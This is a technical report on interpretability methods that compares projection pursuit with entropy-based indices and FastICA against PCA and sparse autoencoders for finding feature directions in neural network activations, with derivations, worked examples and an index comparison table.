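# Projection pursuit with an entropy index, compared with PCA, for finding interpretable directions in neural network activations

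## Activations, feature directions and superposition

Projection pursuit is a statistical method that searches high-dimensional data for directions along which the data, when projected onto a line, look as unlike a Gaussian as possible. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older and much more common method, searches for the directions along which the data vary most. Both methods return a list of directions, and neither needs labeled data.

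A neural network's activations, the intermediate results of its computation, are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Single properties of the input, such as whether a text is in Korean or whether the last word was a surname, often seem to lie along particular directions in that space. Researchers look for these directions so that they can start to describe what the network has computed. PCA is the obvious method to try. The question is whether a search for non-Gaussian directions finds interpretable ones that PCA misses, and how far that holds when a network stores more properties than its space has dimensions.

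### The linear feature model

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a language model, each position is a token, which is a word or part of a word. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose activations have 512 and 1,024 entries.

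They took most of those vectors from the *residual stream*, the running vector in a transformer (the design behind most current language models) that each layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a plain sum. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

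Here $h_0$ is the token's starting vector. The attention term is what layer $k$ brings in from other positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term is what it computes at each position separately. The sum has no preferred coordinate axes. If we rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match, the network computes the same thing, so there is no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the residual stream to be meaningful. The axes do matter inside an MLP block, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately. Researchers call those coordinates neurons.

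The projection of an activation $x$ onto a direction $w$ of length 1 measures how much of that direction the activation contains. It equals $w^\top x$, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. For example, the vector (3, 4) has a projection of 5 onto (0.6, 0.8) and 0 onto (0.8, −0.6).

The hypothesis behind most of this work is that an activation is a weighted sum,

$$x = \sum_i a_i f_i$$

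where each $f_i$ is a *feature direction*, a fixed unit vector for one property of the input, and $a_i$ is how strongly that property is present. Only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out. Working out whether a sentence is sarcastic may take any amount of nonlinear computation. The hypothesis just says that the answer, once computed, goes into the vector along a straight line.

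This hypothesis has decent support. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activations, and adding a direction to a model's activations often changes its output in the expected way. But Barez and colleagues also list counterexamples, including properties spread over several interacting dimensions, and they treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings. Neither PCA nor projection pursuit overcomes this limitation, at least when each searches for one direction at a time, because a single direction captures only part of a property that lies along a curve.

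A direction is *monosemantic* if it responds to one property that a person can describe, and *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated ones. Individual neurons are often polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A feature is *sparse* if its strength is zero on most inputs.

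### More features than dimensions

One explanation for such neurons is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that aren't all at right angles to one another. A set with more directions than dimensions is called *overcomplete*.

The simplest useful example has three features in two dimensions. If the three are equally important and equally sparse, the best arrangement puts their directions 120 degrees apart, so any two have an inner product of −½. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, projecting the activation onto the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. The common ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. When the first two features are present together, the projections are ½, ½ and −1, so both features come out at half their true strength. When all three are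 present, the vectors cancel and the activation is zero.

So the scheme works only as long as features rarely occur together. If each of the three features is present on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about one in twenty of the inputs with any feature has more than one. In exchange for this occasional overlap, the network can represent three features in two dimensions. Spaces with many dimensions allow even more extra features, because they have room for a very large number of nearly perpendicular directions.

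Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. A purely linear network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, much as PCA would. A network with a ReLU at the output did the same when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it represented more features than it had dimensions, arranging them first in opposite pairs and then in other shapes, including a regular pentagon for five features in two dimensions.

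Papers often overstate how certain it is that large language models use superposition. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that they do, as a counterexample from Bricken and colleagues shows. In it, one neuron is either on or off, and four features that never occur together each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours a polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

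Cammarata, who helped make the original case, no longer believes it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that he and a colleague misread their best-known evidence, which came from the image-recognition network InceptionV1. One famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it responded to a V shape that both have, according to a news report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The report also includes an objection from Chris Potts of Stanford University that the essay amounts to little more than a hunch. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main job.

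*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply, examined 23 open models and counted how many MLP neurons each must keep active per token for its predictions to stay nearly unchanged. Google's largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, but a smaller share of its total. These counts don't show whether any individual neuron mixes unrelated things.

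The dispute is mostly about MLP neurons, so it has limited bearing on PCA and projection pursuit. The residual stream has no such neurons, and its feature directions have to be found however the dispute is settled. The number of feature directions does matter, because PCA returns at most one direction per dimension, all at right angles. In the triangle example, it returns two perpendicular lines for three features, and these lines can match at most one of the three.

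### Variance, entropy and kurtosis

PCA subtracts the mean from the activations and computes their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The variance of the data along a unit vector $w$ is $w^\top \Sigma w$. The first principal component is the $w$ that maximizes this variance. Each later component maximizes it among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones, until there are as many components as dimensions.

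Suppose two features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), about 53 degrees apart, and their strengths are uncorrelated, each with variance 1. PCA's first component lies halfway between the two directions and carries 80 percent of the variance (1.6 out of 2), and the second is perpendicular to it. Together the components account for all the variance, but neither lies along a feature direction.

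*Whitening* removes the differences in variance. It replaces each activation $x$, with mean $\mu$, by

$$z = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu)$$

In the example, whitening shrinks the cloud by a factor of 0.79 along the first component and stretches it by 1.58 along the second. The variance is now 1 in every direction, so PCA can no longer rank directions. The two feature directions happen to be perpendicular now, but their variances are the same as those of any other perpendicular pair. Directions can be distinguished only by the shape of the distribution along each one.

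One measure of shape is *entropy*, which scores how spread out and unpredictable a variable $y$ with density $p$ is:

$$H(y) = -\int p(y)\,\ln p(y)\,dy$$

A Gaussian has the highest entropy of any variable with variance 1, at ½ ln(2πe), or about 1.42 using natural logarithms. A Laplace variable with the same variance, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, has an entropy of about 1.35. The difference between the Gaussian's entropy and that of a variable with the same variance is the variable's *negentropy*. Projection pursuit with an entropy index looks for directions along which the data has high negentropy. FastICA, the algorithm used in the largest tests on language models, uses an approximation of negentropy.

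*Excess kurtosis* is easier to compute:

$$\kappa(y) = \frac{E\left[(y-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are now the mean and standard deviation of $y$. The fourth power makes rare, large values count for a great deal, and subtracting 3 sets the Gaussian to zero. A feature that is present on one input in a hundred, always at the same strength, scores about 95. That is the main reason to expect anything from projection pursuit here. If features are sparse, their strengths are wildly non-Gaussian, and a method that hunts for non-Gaussian shapes might hit on their directions without knowing what they mean. The reverse doesn't follow, of course. A direction can be non-Gaussian for dull reasons, such as a handful of freak inputs.

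### Sparse autoencoders

Most current work on feature directions uses neither method. It uses the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its first layer turns an activation $x$ into a long list of strengths $a_i$, none of them negative. Its second layer adds up the matching directions, $\hat{x} = \sum_i a_i f_i$, perhaps with a constant vector on top, and training adjusts both layers to minimise

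$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalises a bad copy, and the second penalises a large total strength, which pushes most of the $a_i$ to zero on any given input. $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The objective favours strengths that are usually zero and occasionally large, the same pattern that gives high kurtosis, so in this respect the SAE is closer to projection pursuit than to PCA. The main difference is that an SAE can have more directions than there are dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 directions on a layer of 512 neurons.

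Dictionary learning of this sort is decades old, and Bricken and colleagues tried several of the classic algorithms before settling on the autoencoder. They chose it because it can handle huge datasets (they used 8 billion activations) and because they worried that the classic algorithms might be powerful enough to find features that the network itself cannot use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the autoencoder's reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures. However, about 65 percent of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens.

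SAEs also give inconsistent results. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. PCA gives the same answer every time, except when components tie in variance. Enthusiasm for reverse-engineering whole networks has also declined. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a substantial shift at Anthropic over the past year towards research with nearer-term uses in safety.

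### What it means to recover a feature

Papers that compare these methods talk about "recovering" features, and they mean at least three different things by it.

The strictest standard is *matching a known direction*. If researchers generate the data themselves, they know the true $f_i$ and can measure the angle between each one and the nearest direction that a method returns. Nobody knows the true $f_i$ for a real language model, so this standard can be used only in theorems and simulations.

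For real models, the usual standard is *labelling*, or whether a person or another language model can say what a direction responds to. Cunningham and colleagues automated this. A language model reads text on which the direction is active, writes a description, and then uses the description to predict how active the direction will be on other text. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. One direction, described as responding to the letter W and words beginning with it, scored 0.55. Another, described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so its description did not help predict its activity.

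A label can also be tested by the direction's *effect* on the output. If the label is right and the network uses the direction, changing the activation along it should change the output as the label predicts. Cunningham and colleagues found a direction that was active only on apostrophes. When they removed it from the residual stream, the score for "s" as the next token fell the most, as one would expect if the direction helps to write "let's".

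A direction can pass one of these tests and fail another. A network may well represent things people have no word for, and a method that found the direction for one of them exactly would still score badly on labelling. A label can also make a feature look better than it is. An SAE feature for words starting with S may fit its description wherever it fires, yet not fire on "short" because a separate feature for that word fires instead.

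Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, gives the clearest example of a feature with a good label that lacks the expected effect. Two features fired when a model read a question asking what colour grass is. The text that activated them and the words they promoted suggested that both were features for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from green to red, but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was connected to the codes that web pages use for colours. When the researchers asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue.

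## How projection pursuit works and what its indices measure

Every projection pursuit method scores directions with a number, the *projection index*, and turns the direction until the score stops rising. PCA is a projection pursuit method whose index is variance, as Jones and Sibson point out in *What is Projection Pursuit?* (1987). Variance works well as an index when the directions with the most variance also have the most structure, which is often but not always the case. Other versions of projection pursuit differ from PCA, and from one another, mainly in their choice of index.

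### Friedman and Tukey's algorithm

The name comes from *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* (Friedman and Tukey, 1974). They had noticed what researchers looked for when exploring data on an interactive display. People tended to settle on views in which many points lay very close together while the cloud as a whole stayed wide. The 1974 index turns that habit into a formula. Write $y_i = w^\top x_i$ for the projection of data point $i$ onto a unit vector $w$. Then

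$$I(w) = s(w)\,d(w), \qquad d(w) = \sum_{i,j} g\big(|y_i - y_j|\big)$$

The spread $s(w)$ is the standard deviation of the projected points after the algorithm drops a fixed fraction of them at each end, so a few extreme points can't inflate it. The local density $d(w)$ scores close pairs using a function $g$, which is highest when two points coincide and falls to zero at a chosen distance $R$. In one version, $g$ falls linearly. A direction that splits the data into two tight, widely separated clumps scores high on both factors.

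The algorithm searches by hill-climbing. It starts from some direction, changes it slightly to raise the index, and repeats until no small change raises it further. The result is only a local maximum, a direction with a higher index than those near it. Each local maximum may be a useful view of the data, so the algorithm restarts from other directions and keeps all the maxima it finds. Jones and Sibson recommend starting from both random directions and the principal axes.

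To avoid finding the same structure twice, Friedman and Tukey restricted later searches to directions perpendicular to the earlier ones. When a view split the data into clusters, they also ran the search again inside each cluster, which they called isolation. Later versions of the method remove the structure by reshaping the data along the direction just found until it looks Gaussian there. They leave the perpendicular coordinates unchanged and search the whole space again.

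The factor $s(w)$ still measures spread, which is a drawback for anyone who wants an alternative to PCA. Doubling the scale of the data along a direction doubles $s$ and roughly halves the average score of a pair, so the two factors partly cancel, but only when the data are much wider than $R$. For example, with Gaussian data, the straight-line score, $R = 1$, no trimming, and $d$ averaged over pairs, a direction with a standard deviation of 0.25 has an index of 0.18, one with a standard deviation of 1 has an index of 0.27, and very wide ones approach 0.28. These directions all have the same shape, so the differences are due to variance alone.

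### Standardising first, and measuring distance from the Gaussian

Jones and Sibson dealt with this by whitening the data before the search, which they call sphering. They reasoned that PCA already extracts the differences in scale, so a second method gains nothing by extracting them again. Huber had independently arrived at much the same framework in his survey *Projection Pursuit* (1985), including a class of indices that don't change when we shift or rescale the data.

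The other change was to define what is uninteresting instead of what is interesting. Friedman and Tukey had designed their index to find clusters, but in one of their most impressive examples it found structure that was not a cluster structure in the usual sense. Jones and Sibson took this as a sign that an index can hardly be aimed at only one kind of structure. They treated the Gaussian as the uninteresting case, as did Huber, and looked for projections as far from it as possible.

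Projection pursuit looks for non-Gaussian directions for two reasons. First, the Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with the same variance, so it is the least structured in that sense. Second, almost all projections of high-dimensional data look close to Gaussian under fairly general conditions, a theorem by Diaconis and Freedman that Cui and Zhou (2019) use to motivate the method in *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing Data*. A random direction adds up many coordinates with small weights, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian whatever the distributions of the coordinates. We are therefore unlikely to find a strongly non-Gaussian direction by picking directions at random.

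In the printed discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, Gower objected that whitening exaggerates distances along directions in which the data originally varied little. If three clusters lie in a plane and the data vary only slightly outside it, whitening stretches that slight variation until it is as large as the variation within the plane, and the clusters become harder to see.

This objection is fair for distances measured in whitened space but weaker for a search over single directions, because whitening doesn't add or remove any projections. Each direction in the original space corresponds to one in the whitened space along which the data have the same shape and differ only in scale. But whitening also gives all directions the same variance, so in a layer with 512 dimensions, a direction that carried 0.001% of the original variance counts as much in the search as the first principal component.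 This helps if the network stores a rare feature in that direction, but hurts if the direction contains only noise that is slightly non-Gaussian.

### Four indices

In what follows, $y$ is the projection of the whitened data onto a unit vector. It has mean 0, variance 1 and density $p$.

Jones and Sibson worked out what the local density factor in the 1974 index really measures. If we put a small bump on each projected point and add the bumps up, we get a *kernel density estimate*, a smooth guess at $p$. Summing $g$ over all pairs amounts to reading off the height of this estimate at every data point and adding the readings. Up to a constant, $d(w)$ is therefore an estimate of

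$$\int p(y)^2\,dy$$

Which density makes this smallest? We hold the total probability and the variance fixed, with multipliers $\lambda$ and $\mu$, and set the derivative of $\int p^2 - \lambda \int p - \mu \int y^2 p$ with respect to $p$ to zero. This gives $2p = \lambda + \mu y^2$ wherever $p$ is positive, which is a parabola. The two constraints then fix its size:

$$p(y) = \frac{3}{20\sqrt{5}}\,(5 - y^2), \qquad |y| \le \sqrt{5}$$

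The integral is 0.268 for this density and 0.282 for a Gaussian. So on standardised data, maximising the 1974 index finds directions whose density departs from an upside-down parabola, and a Gaussian direction scores higher than a parabolic one.

Replacing $p^2$ with $p \ln p$ solves the problem, because the same calculation now makes $\ln p$ quadratic in $y$, and only the Gaussian density has that form. The resulting index, $\int p \ln p$, is minus the entropy. At variance 1 it differs from negentropy by a constant, so the two rank directions identically. Huber also suggested this index, and *New Approximations of Differential Entropy* (Hyvärinen, 1997) calls entropy the best choice for projection pursuit. The index depends on the data being standardised, because multiplying a variable by $\alpha$ adds $\ln|\alpha|$ to its entropy. On raw data, a search for low entropy therefore tends to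 favour low-variance directions whatever the shape of their distributions, which is roughly the reverse of PCA.

The density $p$ is a nuisance to estimate, so Jones and Sibson also derived an approximation that avoids it. Write $p = \varphi(1 + \varepsilon)$, where $\varphi$ is the Gaussian density and $\varepsilon$ is a small correction that leaves the mean and variance alone. To leading order the negentropy is $\tfrac12 \int \varphi\,\varepsilon^2$. Next, expand $\varepsilon$ in Hermite polynomials, a standard family of polynomials suited to the Gaussian, and keep the cubic and quartic terms. Their coefficients are the skewness and the excess kurtosis divided by 6 and by 24. The polynomials are orthogonal under $\varphi$, with squared lengths of 6 and 24, and the integral reduces to

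$$J(y) \approx \frac{\text{skew}(y)^2}{12} + \frac{\kappa(y)^2}{48}$$

where skewness is $E[y^3]$ and $\kappa$ is the excess kurtosis.

The fourth index is the one behind FastICA. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, the standard textbook, replace the powers of $y$ with a function $G$ that grows more slowly:

$$J_G(y) \propto \big(E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)]\big)^2, \qquad G(y) = \ln\cosh y$$

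Here $\nu$ is a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and variance 1. Near zero, $\ln\cosh y$ behaves like $y^2/2$, and far from zero it behaves like $|y|$. Its average is about 0.375 for a Gaussian, lower for sparse variables, and higher for flat ones. The index squares the difference from the Gaussian average, so both sparse and flat variables score above zero. A Gaussian scores zero, but other variables can too. Since $G$ takes the same value at $y$ and $-y$, the index doesn't directly measure asymmetry, unlike the moment formula, which has a skewness term. The textbook gives a longer version with an extra term for asymmetry.

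The table gives the values of the four indices for five distributions, all with variance 1. The last distribution is a crude model of a feature direction, in which the feature is present on 1 percent of inputs, always at the same strength, and supplies three quarters of the variance. Gaussian noise supplies the rest. The final column omits the constant of proportionality.

| Distribution | Integral of $p^2$ | Negentropy | Moment approximation | Log cosh index |
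|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parabolic | 0.268 | 0.046 | 0.015 | 0.0003 |
| Gaussian | 0.282 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.289 | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.0007 |
| Laplace | 0.354 | 0.072 | 0.19 | 0.0013 |
| Sparse feature plus noise | 0.553 | 0.64 | 63 | 0.033 |

The sparse feature scores highest on every index, as we want, but negentropy ranks the uniform distribution above the Laplace, while the other three indices do the reverse. Projection pursuit with an entropy index can therefore favour noticeably different directions depending on how entropy is estimated. A direct estimate would rank flat, evenly filled directions higher than the approximations do, because the approximations favour peaks with long tails.

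The moment formula also overstates the negentropy of the sparse feature by a factor of about a hundred, because its derivation assumes a density close to Gaussian and this one is far from it. Jones and Sibson acknowledged using the formula far outside its range, and argued that the balance between its two terms mattered more than the accuracy of the total. This is mostly right for a search, which only compares directions with each other, but the formula distorts those comparisons too. The sparse feature exceeds the Laplace variable by a factor of about 9 in negentropy, 25 on the log cosh index and more than 300 on the moment index.

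### Non-Gaussian views and useful views

Jones and Sibson tried the entropy index on six measurements of each of 74 flea beetles from three species, without using the species labels in the search. Because their density estimate smooths the data and widens it slightly, a perfectly Gaussian direction scores about −1.50. The first three principal components scored −1.44, −1.49 and −1.48. Searches starting from these components reached −1.35, −1.32 and −1.41, and the resulting directions each separated a different species from the other two, the last less cleanly. They also searched for planes, using a two-dimensional version of the moment index. One of the resulting planes separated all three species, while the plane of the first two principal components showed little obvious structure.

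That is a very good result for the method, but the same example also shows a weakness. Jones and Sibson used a standard technique that relies on the labels to find a single direction that separates all three species. That direction scored only −1.43 and was nowhere near a local maximum, because three equal groups in a row are closer to a Gaussian than one small group set apart from a large one. Other local maxima showed a pair of possible outliers or little of interest. Gower thought this called the whole criterion into question, because it seemed to pick out lopsided projections and miss symmetrical ones.

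This bias may mostly help in finding features in a network, because a sparse feature is the extreme case of a small group set apart from a large one. Projection pursuit may miss directions for graded properties, such as how formal a text is, if their strengths cluster around a middle value and tail off on both sides. These directions could be interpretable even though they look Gaussian.

Cui and Zhou directly compared PCA with projection pursuit, using a log cosh index, on real data. They used both methods to plot seven tables of gene activity in single blood cells whose types were already known. PCA kept cells of the same type closer together. They judged this from the plots rather than with a score, and grouping cells tightly on a scatter plot is a different goal from finding directions that can each be interpreted on their own.

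### What the indices cost, and what outliers do to them

Jones and Sibson had small datasets in mind, usually with between four and ten variables. Their largest reported run had 3,000 cases in 10 dimensions. Activation datasets have millions of cases in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so projection pursuit on them takes far more computation.

The two indices that involve the density need a new kernel estimate for every direction the search visits. Comparing all pairs of $N$ points takes on the order of $N^2$ steps. Jones and Sibson reduced this to roughly $N$ by sorting the points into a fine grid, so the computation is still practical for one-dimensional projections. Choosing the kernel width is harder. They suggest $N^{-0.2}$ for standardised data and found the index fairly insensitive to it, but they also report that too wide a kernel misses interesting views and too narrow a one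 produces too many dull ones. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the kernel approach very error-prone because it depends so heavily on the width. For a million activations, the suggested width is 0.063 standard deviations, which would blur the sharpest peak of a sparse feature whose "off" values all lie within 0.01 standard deviations of each other.

Researchers still sometimes estimate entropy directly. In *Refining Invariant Coordinate Selection via Local Projection Pursuit*, Dümbgen, Gysel and Perler (2021) use a faster method to find promising projections, then improve them by gradient descent on an estimated entropy. They add the second step because a slightly misaligned projection can blur an otherwise clear cluster pattern. They apply this to general multivariate data, not to neural networks.

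In low dimensions, the moment index can be computed for any direction from two tables of third and fourth moments, without going back to the data once the tables are built. In 10 dimensions the tables have 935 distinct entries. In 512 dimensions, the width of the smaller Pythia model's activations, they have about 2.9 billion, and it makes more sense to project the data again for each direction. The log cosh index takes about as much computation as projecting the data again. Each evaluation takes one pass through the data to project it and one average, and there is no bump width to choose.

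When the dimension is large, Jones and Sibson advise running PCA first and discarding the components with small variance. This saves a lot of computation, but it selects directions by variance before the search for non-Gaussian shapes begins. The search will therefore miss any feature that lies mainly in the discarded components.

The indices differ most in how they respond to outliers. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of 1,000 standardised values, one of which equals 10. That value alone contributes $10^4/1000 = 10$ to the average fourth power, so the excess kurtosis is at least 7, more than twice that of a Laplace variable, even if the other 999 values look perfectly Gaussian. The average of $\ln\cosh y$ rises by only about 0.009, a quarter of the gap between a Laplace variable and a Gaussian. Friedman and Tukey's trimming also reduces the effect of outliers on the spread factor.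 Jones and Sibson preferred to let outliers show up so that the analyst could inspect them and, if necessary, remove them.

Damping the large values doesn't matter much when we look for sparse features. In the table, the sparse feature scores well on the log cosh index mainly because 99 percent of its values are close to zero, and the index captures those values well.

Whitening limits this robustness. Suppose one input among 1,000 is so extreme that it supplies nearly all the variance along some direction. After whitening, that input has a value of about 32 along that direction and all the others are close to zero. The log cosh index for this direction is about 0.12, nearly four times the score of the sparse feature. A slow-growing $G$ protects against moderately large values, but not against values that distort the variance used for whitening.

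### One-unit FastICA

*Independent component analysis* (ICA) came out of a different problem, separating mixed signals. When two people talk in a room with two microphones, each microphone records a weighted sum of their voices. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) use this example in their widely read tutorial, *Independent Component Analysis*, to introduce the general model $x = As$, in which an unknown matrix $A$ mixes unknown independent sources $s$. The task is to recover $A$ and $s$ from $x$ alone. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one can look for a source by searching for the least Gaussian projection. This search is projection pursuit, and under the right assumptions it provably finds the sources.

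FastICA is an algorithm for carrying out this search quickly. In its one-unit form it looks for a single direction. Let $z$ be the whitened data and $w$ a unit vector. The aim is to maximise the log cosh index of $w^\top z$. Because the index is the square of a difference, its maxima normally lie where $E[G(w^\top z)]$ itself is either largest or smallest. With $g$ for the derivative of $G$, those points on the unit sphere satisfy

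$$E\big[z\,g(w^\top z)\big] + \beta w = 0$$

for some number $\beta$, the multiplier that enforces unit length.

Newton's method solves such an equation by repeatedly dividing the left-hand side by its own derivative. Here the derivative is the matrix $E[zz^\top g'(w^\top z)] + \beta I$, and inverting it at every step would be expensive. FastICA avoids the inversion by treating the two factors inside the average as if they were unrelated. Whitening makes $E[zz^\top]$ the identity matrix, so the derivative becomes $\big(E[g'(w^\top z)] + \beta\big) I$, which is just a number times the identity. The Newton step is then

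$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{E[z\,g(w^\top z)] + \beta w}{E[g'(w^\top z)] + \beta}$$

Now multiply through by the denominator. That changes only the length of $w$, and possibly its sign, neither of which matters. The terms in $\beta$ cancel, and what is left is the whole algorithm:

$$w \leftarrow E\big[z\,g(w^\top z)\big] - E\big[g'(w^\top z)\big]\,w, \qquad w \leftarrow \frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

For $G = \ln\cosh$, $g = \tanh$ and $g' = 1 - \tanh^2$. The loop repeats until the direction of $w$ stops changing, and it has no step size to tune.

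The speed of this method is easiest to see with $G(y) = y^4/4$, which makes it a search on kurtosis. If the whitened data come from two independent sources with the same kurtosis, lying along perpendicular axes, and $w$ has coordinates $(q_1, q_2)$ on those axes, one step turns them into a multiple of $(q_1^3, q_2^3)$. When $w$ starts at (0.8, 0.6), 37 degrees from the nearer source, the angle drops to 23 degrees after one step, 4.3 after two and 0.02 after three. Hyvärinen and colleagues prove that the log cosh version converges at a similar rate near a solution when the source has a symmetric distribution, and somewhat more slowly otherwise. The proofs assume that the model $x = As$ holds exactly, so they suggest but do not guarantee similar convergence on activations.

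No step in the algorithm requires the sources to exist. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the search returns independent components if the ICA model holds and projection pursuit directions if it doesn't. One-unit FastICA is therefore projection pursuit in Jones and Sibson's sense, with their whitening, an approximate entropy index and a faster optimization method.

### The orthogonality constraint

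We usually need more than one direction. We could run the one-unit algorithm many times from random starting points and keep every distinct answer, much as Friedman and Tukey did. The textbook advises against this for finding many components, because different runs can repeatedly converge on the same direction. Full FastICA prevents this by forcing the directions apart.

The justification comes from the whitening. For two directions $w_i$ and $w_j$, the correlation between the projections is

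$$E\big[(w_i^\top z)(w_j^\top z)\big] = w_i^\top w_j$$

Independent sources are uncorrelated, so their directions must be perpendicular in whitened space. To enforce this, the one-at-a-time version of FastICA subtracts from each new $w$, after every step, its components along the directions already found. Errors in the early directions therefore carry over into later ones. The symmetric version updates all the directions together as rows of a matrix $W$. After each step, it replaces $W$ with $(WW^\top)^{-1/2}W$, which makes the rows perpendicular while treating them all equally.

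Directions that are perpendicular in whitened space need not be perpendicular in activation space. Take the two features from earlier, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). PCA missed both, but FastICA can return them because whitening makes them perpendicular. FastICA gives two vectors for each feature. To measure the strength of the first feature, we project the activation onto (1, −0.75), which is perpendicular to the second feature's direction, so the second feature doesn't affect the result. To add the first feature to an activation, we use its own direction, (1, 0). For a principal component these two vectors are the same, so PCA users don't need to distinguish them. With ICA, labeling a direction by the texts that activate it relies on the projection vector, but steering a model should use the feature's own direction.

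The constraint causes two problems. If the strengths of two features are correlated, their reading vectors are not perpendicular in whitened space, so FastICA must get at least one of them wrong. A correlation of 0.3 puts the vectors 73 degrees apart, and the symmetric version, which splits the error equally, would miss each by nearly 9 degrees. More seriously, a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, so for the three features in two dimensions, full FastICA returns two directions, as PCA does.

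This limit comes from the constraint, not the index. Restarting the one-unit search, or removing structure by reshaping the data, can in principle produce more directions than there are dimensions, but the index may not have a separate maximum for each feature in that case.

### Interpretability in projection pursuit, and its use on language models

*Interpretable Projection Pursuit* (Morton, 1989), a Stanford thesis, modifies projection pursuit to give up some accuracy in return for simpler results. In the thesis, simplicity is a property of the coefficients, since a direction that combines two of the original variables is easier to explain than one that combines twenty. This focus on coefficients makes the thesis less useful for this report than its title suggests.

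That is sensible when each variable already means something, such as the length of a beetle's leg. But the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning, so a direction with two nonzero coefficients is no easier to understand than any other. Neither Morton's criterion nor any of the four indices measures whether a person could label a direction.

Nobody appears to have applied Friedman and Tukey's original index, or a search on a directly estimated entropy, to the activations of a language model. Other work on neural networks uses projection pursuit for different purposes. *FRAPPE* (Jacobellis and Yadwadkar, 2026) uses it to build an image compressor whose encoder consists of 21 projections learned one after another. Each new projection is trained to reduce the error left by the earlier ones, regardless of how non-Gaussian the projected data are.

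Tests on language models have used FastICA instead, so they evaluate an approximate index and the orthogonality constraint together. If FastICA misses a feature that a sparse autoencoder finds, that feature's direction may have scored low on the index, or the constraint may have ruled it out because a neighbouring direction was already taken. Repeating the one-unit search on the same activations from many starting points, without the constraint, would help distinguish these explanations. This would not take much compute at the width of a small model like Pythia-70M.

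## Theory when features do not outnumber dimensions

Both methods are close to their best case when a network stores no more features than its activations have dimensions and the strengths of those features vary independently. PCA still recovers the features only if their directions and variances happen to be arranged in a particular way. A search for non-Gaussian directions doesn't need that arrangement, though it still relies on the features being independent.

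### What the covariance determines

Take the activation as a weighted sum of feature directions, $x = \sum_i a_i f_i$, and let the strengths $a_i$ be uncorrelated with variances $\sigma_i^2$. The covariance matrix is then

$$\Sigma = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, f_i f_i^\top$$

If the directions are orthogonal, then $\Sigma f_j = \sigma_j^2 f_j$, so each feature direction is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with the feature's variance as its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ are the principal components. If the variances are also all different, these eigenvectors are unique up to sign. PCA therefore recovers every feature direction when the directions are orthogonal and the features are uncorrelated with distinct variances, even if the features are Gaussian.

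How much the variances must differ depends on how far the other two conditions fail. Take two orthogonal features whose strengths have a correlation of 0.1. The principal components miss the feature directions by 3.8 degrees if the variances are 4 and 1, and by 32 degrees if they are 1.1 and 1.

PCA cannot identify the features when their variances are equal. If $d$ orthogonal features in $d$ dimensions all have variance $\sigma^2$, then $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, so every direction has the same variance and any rotation of the axes gives equally valid principal components. A program will still return one particular set of components, because the variances in a finite sample are never exactly equal, but a new sample would give a different set.

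This is a special case of a more general ambiguity, which De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000), in *An introduction to independent component analysis*, describe as an unknown orthogonal factor. Put the vectors $\sigma_i f_i$ side by side as the columns of a matrix $F$, so that $\Sigma = FF^\top$. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$,

$$(FQ)(FQ)^\top = FQQ^\top F^\top = \Sigma$$

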